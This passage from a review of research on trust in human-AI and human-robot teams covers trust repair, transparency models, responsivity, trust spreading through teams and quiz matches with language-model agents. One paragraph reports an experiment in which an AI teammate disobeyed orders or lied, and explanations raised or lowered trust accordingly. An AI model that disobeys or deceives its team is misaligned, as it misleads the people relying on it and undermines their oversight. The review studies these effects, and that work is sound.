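In Lee and Moray's equation, trust recovers only through inertia and better results. In 2018 Ewart de Visser, Richard Pak and Tyler Shaw argued that more autonomous machines should repair trust actively, as people do by apologising or explaining themselves. De Visser and others later proposed that partners build up "relationship equity", a balance of goodwill that grows with good experiences and shrinks with bad ones. A relationship with a machine that has a long good record could then last through a mistake that would end a newer one. Guo and Yang's running totals of success and failure behave similarly. De Visser's group also wanted machines to lower trust when it is too high, for example by warning that a success was partly luck.

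In 2021, Esther Kox and colleagues tested whether apologies restore trust in an artificial partner. Participants carried out a mission in a game resembling a first-person shooter, during which the partner failed to detect an approaching enemy. The partner then expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the partner expressed regret, and it recovered more when the partner also explained the failure.

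This result is awkward for anyone who wants trust to match capability, because an expression of regret gives no information about whether the partner will detect the next enemy, while an explanation might. People may have taken the regret as a sign that the partner would try harder, which is a reasonable inference about a human colleague but not about a scripted program.

In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with 240 people whose robot co-worker made three mistakes. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This limit on repair may be a good thing, because a robot's promise to do better is weak evidence that it will improve after it has broken that promise twice.

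The effect of an explanation on trust also depends on the kind of failure. In an online experiment by Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed orders but lowered trust in one that had lied. Lee and See's three grounds suggest that this is because an explanation can show that a disobedient teammate was pursuing the team's goal, but confirms that a lying one meant to deceive.

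In all of these tests, the experimenters decided in advance how the machine would fail, and its messages did not improve its performance. An engineer who wants repaired trust to be warranted would have the machine report what has changed since the failure, then measure whether people's trust drops again if nothing has changed.

### What an agent should reveal

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of transparency with three levels. Suppose a drone proposes a change to its route. The first level shows the drone's current state and plan, such as a turn to the north. The second adds the reason for the plan, perhaps that a storm lies ahead. The third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty, for example that the drone will probably arrive four minutes late. The model is more specific than earlier advice to make automation understandable,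 because a designer can build a display for each level and compare them.

Comparisons of more and less transparent agents gave mixed results. Schelble and colleagues report that more transparency raised performance and trust in some studies, and that people were more complacent when an agent revealed little. But more information sometimes increased workload, and a detailed display could also make people less watchful, possibly because they treat a full explanation as a sign that someone has already checked the plan.

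Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment on a program that proposed new routes for drones. When people could see the reason for a proposed change, they complied twice as often, and the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Trust seems to matter less when people can judge a proposal on its merits, for example because they can see a storm on the map. The doubled compliance is good only if the proposals were sound.

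Machine learning makes the second level harder to provide. Lyons and colleagues mention agents that learned to fly a spaceship in a cooperative video game. The agents spin as they fly, for no reason a human partner would recognise, but people still work with them. An agent that learns by trial and error may have no reasons it can show, so its partner has to rely on its behaviour.

Chen's group extended the model in 2020 to cover teamwork. An agent should also convey how team members' roles depend on each other and what each member is good at, according to the summary in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024).

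### From calibration to responsiveness

John Lee revised his theory in a 2021 paper with Erin Chiou, which the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes at length. Chiou and Lee argue that calibrated trust is not enough for good joint performance. If a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing exactly how reliable the machine is will hardly help. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that is worse than its user. Suppose an engineer would catch 95 of 100 faults on a gauge and a program would catch 90. Leaving the gauge to the program means missing five additional faults, but it is worthwhile if it frees her to catch ten more serious ones elsewhere.

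They borrow a tool from social psychology called a situation structure, a table of what each partner gains from each combination of choices. Suppose a firefighter and a robot are searching different parts of a building, and either can break off to help the other. Helping costs the helper 2 points on its own search and gains the other 5. In each cell, the firefighter's result comes first:

| | Robot helps | Robot keeps searching |
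|---|---|---|
| **Firefighter helps** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Firefighter keeps searching** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

When a firefighter and a robot search a building for casualties, either may need the other's help. Each does better individually by continuing to search, whatever the other does, but the team does best if both help. The firefighter may know that the robot finds 90% of casualties without knowing whether it will come when she calls. Chiou and Lee call this a problem of cooperation, in which trust directly affects the result. If the two only had to agree on which staircase to use, they would have a problem of coordination, which a clear signal would mostly solve, and trust would matter less.

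Chiou and Lee want designers to aim for responsivity as well as calibration. Responsivity is how well a machine adapts to the person and the situation. A responsive robot might detect that the firefighter has stopped moving and offer to break off its search. People learn a lot about a partner's priorities when it gives something up to help. The aim is a resilient relationship, one that keeps working when goals change unexpectedly.

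The theory explains why an accurate machine can be a poor partner, and its tables let researchers compare experiments that look different. Judging when a machine is responsive enough is harder, because a robot that abandoned its search at every call would seem very responsive but wouldn't find anyone. The table also assumes that the robot has something of its own to lose, but designers choose what the robot counts as a gain, so they could remove the conflict by scoring it on the team's total. Real conflicts are more likely when the machine serves someone else, such as a headquarters with different priorities.

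The National Academies committee, writing for the US Air Force, warned that people may distrust even an AI system that performs well if it acts on information they don't have. A pilot told to turn back by a system that has detected a distant threat may think the system has failed. In 2022 the committee judged that research had focused too much on reliance and compliance. It recommended six lines of work: the effects of goals on trust, directability, cooperation as a measure of trust, distrust as a separate attitude, models of how trust changes over time, and the spread of trust through networks.

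### Trust between several people and machines

Most models of trust describe one person and one machine. But a nurse may never use an AI system and still depend on a doctor who does. Enid Montague, Jie Xu and Erin Chiou showed in 2014 that trust in a technology also affects such passive users. In 2021 Huang and colleagues proposed "distributed dynamic team trust", which covers trust between people, trust in machines, and how both change over time.

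Colleagues can also change each other's trust by talking. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team with an AI described how they saw and reacted to other members' trust or distrust. In a separate study of how trust and distrust spread between teams, Duan and colleagues found that people placed more trust in someone spreading trust or distrust if that person belonged to their own group.

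Distrust that spreads through a team could worsen the feedback loop that Lee and See described. One engineer who distrusts a system after it performs badly one morning might persuade four colleagues to switch it off, and then nobody would see that it was working again. Trust can also spread, as it did among F-16 pilots who heard true stories of rescues.

Studies of human-AI teams are hard to combine because they use the word "team" for different arrangements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full. Twenty-seven were about one person with an AI, and 14 of these used the language of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of the 23 about groups of human peers. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, although a colleague who can't see it has little basis for trusting or doubting it. Shi and colleagues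 chose the papers for variety, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Their warning that one label can cover different evidence is still sound, because "trust fell" could mean that a doctor lost faith in an AI system or that nurses lost faith in the doctor, and an average of the two results would not describe either change.

### Managing trust before it breaks

McGrath and colleagues built the CHAI-T framework to bring team processes into models of trust, adapting a standard model from research on human teams. Its inputs are the characteristics of the people, the technology and the setting. Ten team processes, such as planning, monitoring progress and handling conflict, turn these inputs into trust and results, which become inputs to the next episode of work.

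Suppose an AI monitors a radio telescope and alerts an astronomer to a reading it can't identify. The episode ends when she resolves the alert and gives the AI feedback, and her trust at that point affects how closely she monitors the AI next time. In this framework, the same feature can have different effects at different stages. Explanations might build trust in a new team but matter less once the astronomer knows how the system behaves.

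CHAI-T is a proposed framework that no experiment has yet tested. By one count, more than 470 factors may affect trust in AI, and McGrath and colleagues leave researchers to choose the relevant ones for each application. This is sensible, but it makes the framework as a whole hard to refute. Researchers can still test particular claims, such as the one about explanations, by following the same teams for months.

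Other researchers want to act before trust fails. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) distinguishes preventing low trust through design from repairing trust afterwards. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose "trust satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task, for robots that search dangerous places with emergency crews. Trust in these teams can shift even when nothing has gone wrong, because the robot moves out of sight or the task becomes more serious.

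The required level of trust therefore changes too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew's trust in a robot is 65 out of 100, and that searching an empty corridor requires 50 while moving a casualty requires 80. To move the casualty, the crew could try to raise its trust by 15 points in the middle of a fire, or it could let a person steer the robot while it lifts, which might reduce the requirement to 60. Mayer and colleagues had similarly compared trust with the risk a person sees, but Webb and Hunt add a practical way to change how much trust is required. Lowering the requirement is often safer because nobody has to be persuaded to trust the robot more.

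Webb and Hunt propose surveying the crew's trust before a mission, explaining how the robot makes decisions and agreeing when a person takes control. A robot that has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian to leave should pass the decision to a person. During the mission, the system would estimate trust from signals such as eye movements or how closely a person and a robot move in step, and adjust the robot's behaviour. These estimates are the weakest part of the plan, since people may move in step with a robot because the corridor is narrow rather than because they trust it. Nobody has yet tested the whole plan. It does include lowering trust when a robot is poorly suited to a task, which many earlier proposals for trust-aware robots left out.

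### Quiz teams with real AI agents

In most experiments on AI teammates, the partner followed a script, was a person posing as an AI, or used technology that is now old. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead used agents built on language models. They ran 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 agents. Before each round, each team picked two agents, which it knew only by nickname. The choice mattered because the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

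The matches had two kinds of questions. In the first, any player or agent could buzz in alone while a moderator read the clues, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent interrupted a question about a figure in a top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately. In the second kind, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

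Muting is a decision about whether to let a machine act alone, while the second kind of question resembles the usual experiment on advice. A muted agent still gave advice, so a team could reject its judgement about when to buzz but keep using its knowledge. Lee and See wanted trust to be functionally specific in this way.

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. The teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of muting decisions came later than the best moment, often after the agent had lost points, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average. Some delay is unavoidable, because a team has no reason to mute an agent until it sees the agent fail.

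With advice, the teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them 1.7% of the time. Mistakes came mainly when the agents disagreed. If the team's first answer was wrong and one agent made the same mistake, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. Using the agents' confidence scores to settle disagreements between people and AI worked about as well as guessing.

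A second machine can thus make a person's error harder to correct, which models of one person and one machine can't represent. Agreement between two sources is much weaker evidence when a question misleads both in the same way than when their errors are independent. These questions had been written to be difficult for both people and AI.

Teams' errors on the second kind of question fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, which suggests that they learned how to use the agents. But the rounds had different themes, so later questions may have been easier. The design also favoured teamwork, because the writers looked for questions on which people and AI had different strengths.

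These are some of the best data on trust in capable AI teammates, because the agents made their own mistakes and the players cared about winning. But the players were quiz experts, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Gor and colleagues also inferred trust from choices. If its human players are faster, a team may mute an agent it trusts, so the matches are better evidence about reliance than about trust.

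### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued against calling a machine a "teammate", because people are responsible for what they do with it and the word suggests that it shares the blame. He prefers that designers build powerful tools that people control. In 2023, Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson similarly argued that collaboration implies partners of similar standing, which a commercial product lacks.

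In a 1996 experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues had some people work interdependently with a computer. Schelble and colleagues report that these people thought the computer's information was of higher quality and conformed to it more. This result supports the worry about overtrust, since depending on a computer doesn't improve its information, yet researchers often cite the experiment in favour of AI teammates.

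Supporters of the idea of AI teammates reply that people respond socially to machines whatever designers call them, so research on teams helps to predict what people will do. Schelble and colleagues also cite experiments in which performance tended to be worse when people saw an agent as a tool. Partners can depend on each other without having equal responsibility. For example, a blind person and a guide dog depend on each other, but people don't hold the dog responsible for accidents.

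The guide dog is a good argument for designing for interdependence, but not for calling a machine a teammate. A designer can make an agent observable and easy to redirect without telling anyone that it is a colleague. Responsibility also depends more on who has the authority to act than on what the machine is called. Webb and Hunt refer to human-robot teams throughout, yet they want every crew to agree before a mission on who is morally and legally responsible for what the robot does.

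The claim about overtrust is easier to test than the claim about responsibility. Researchers could give the same coding agent to two groups of programmers, introduce it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and count how many of its errors each group lets through.
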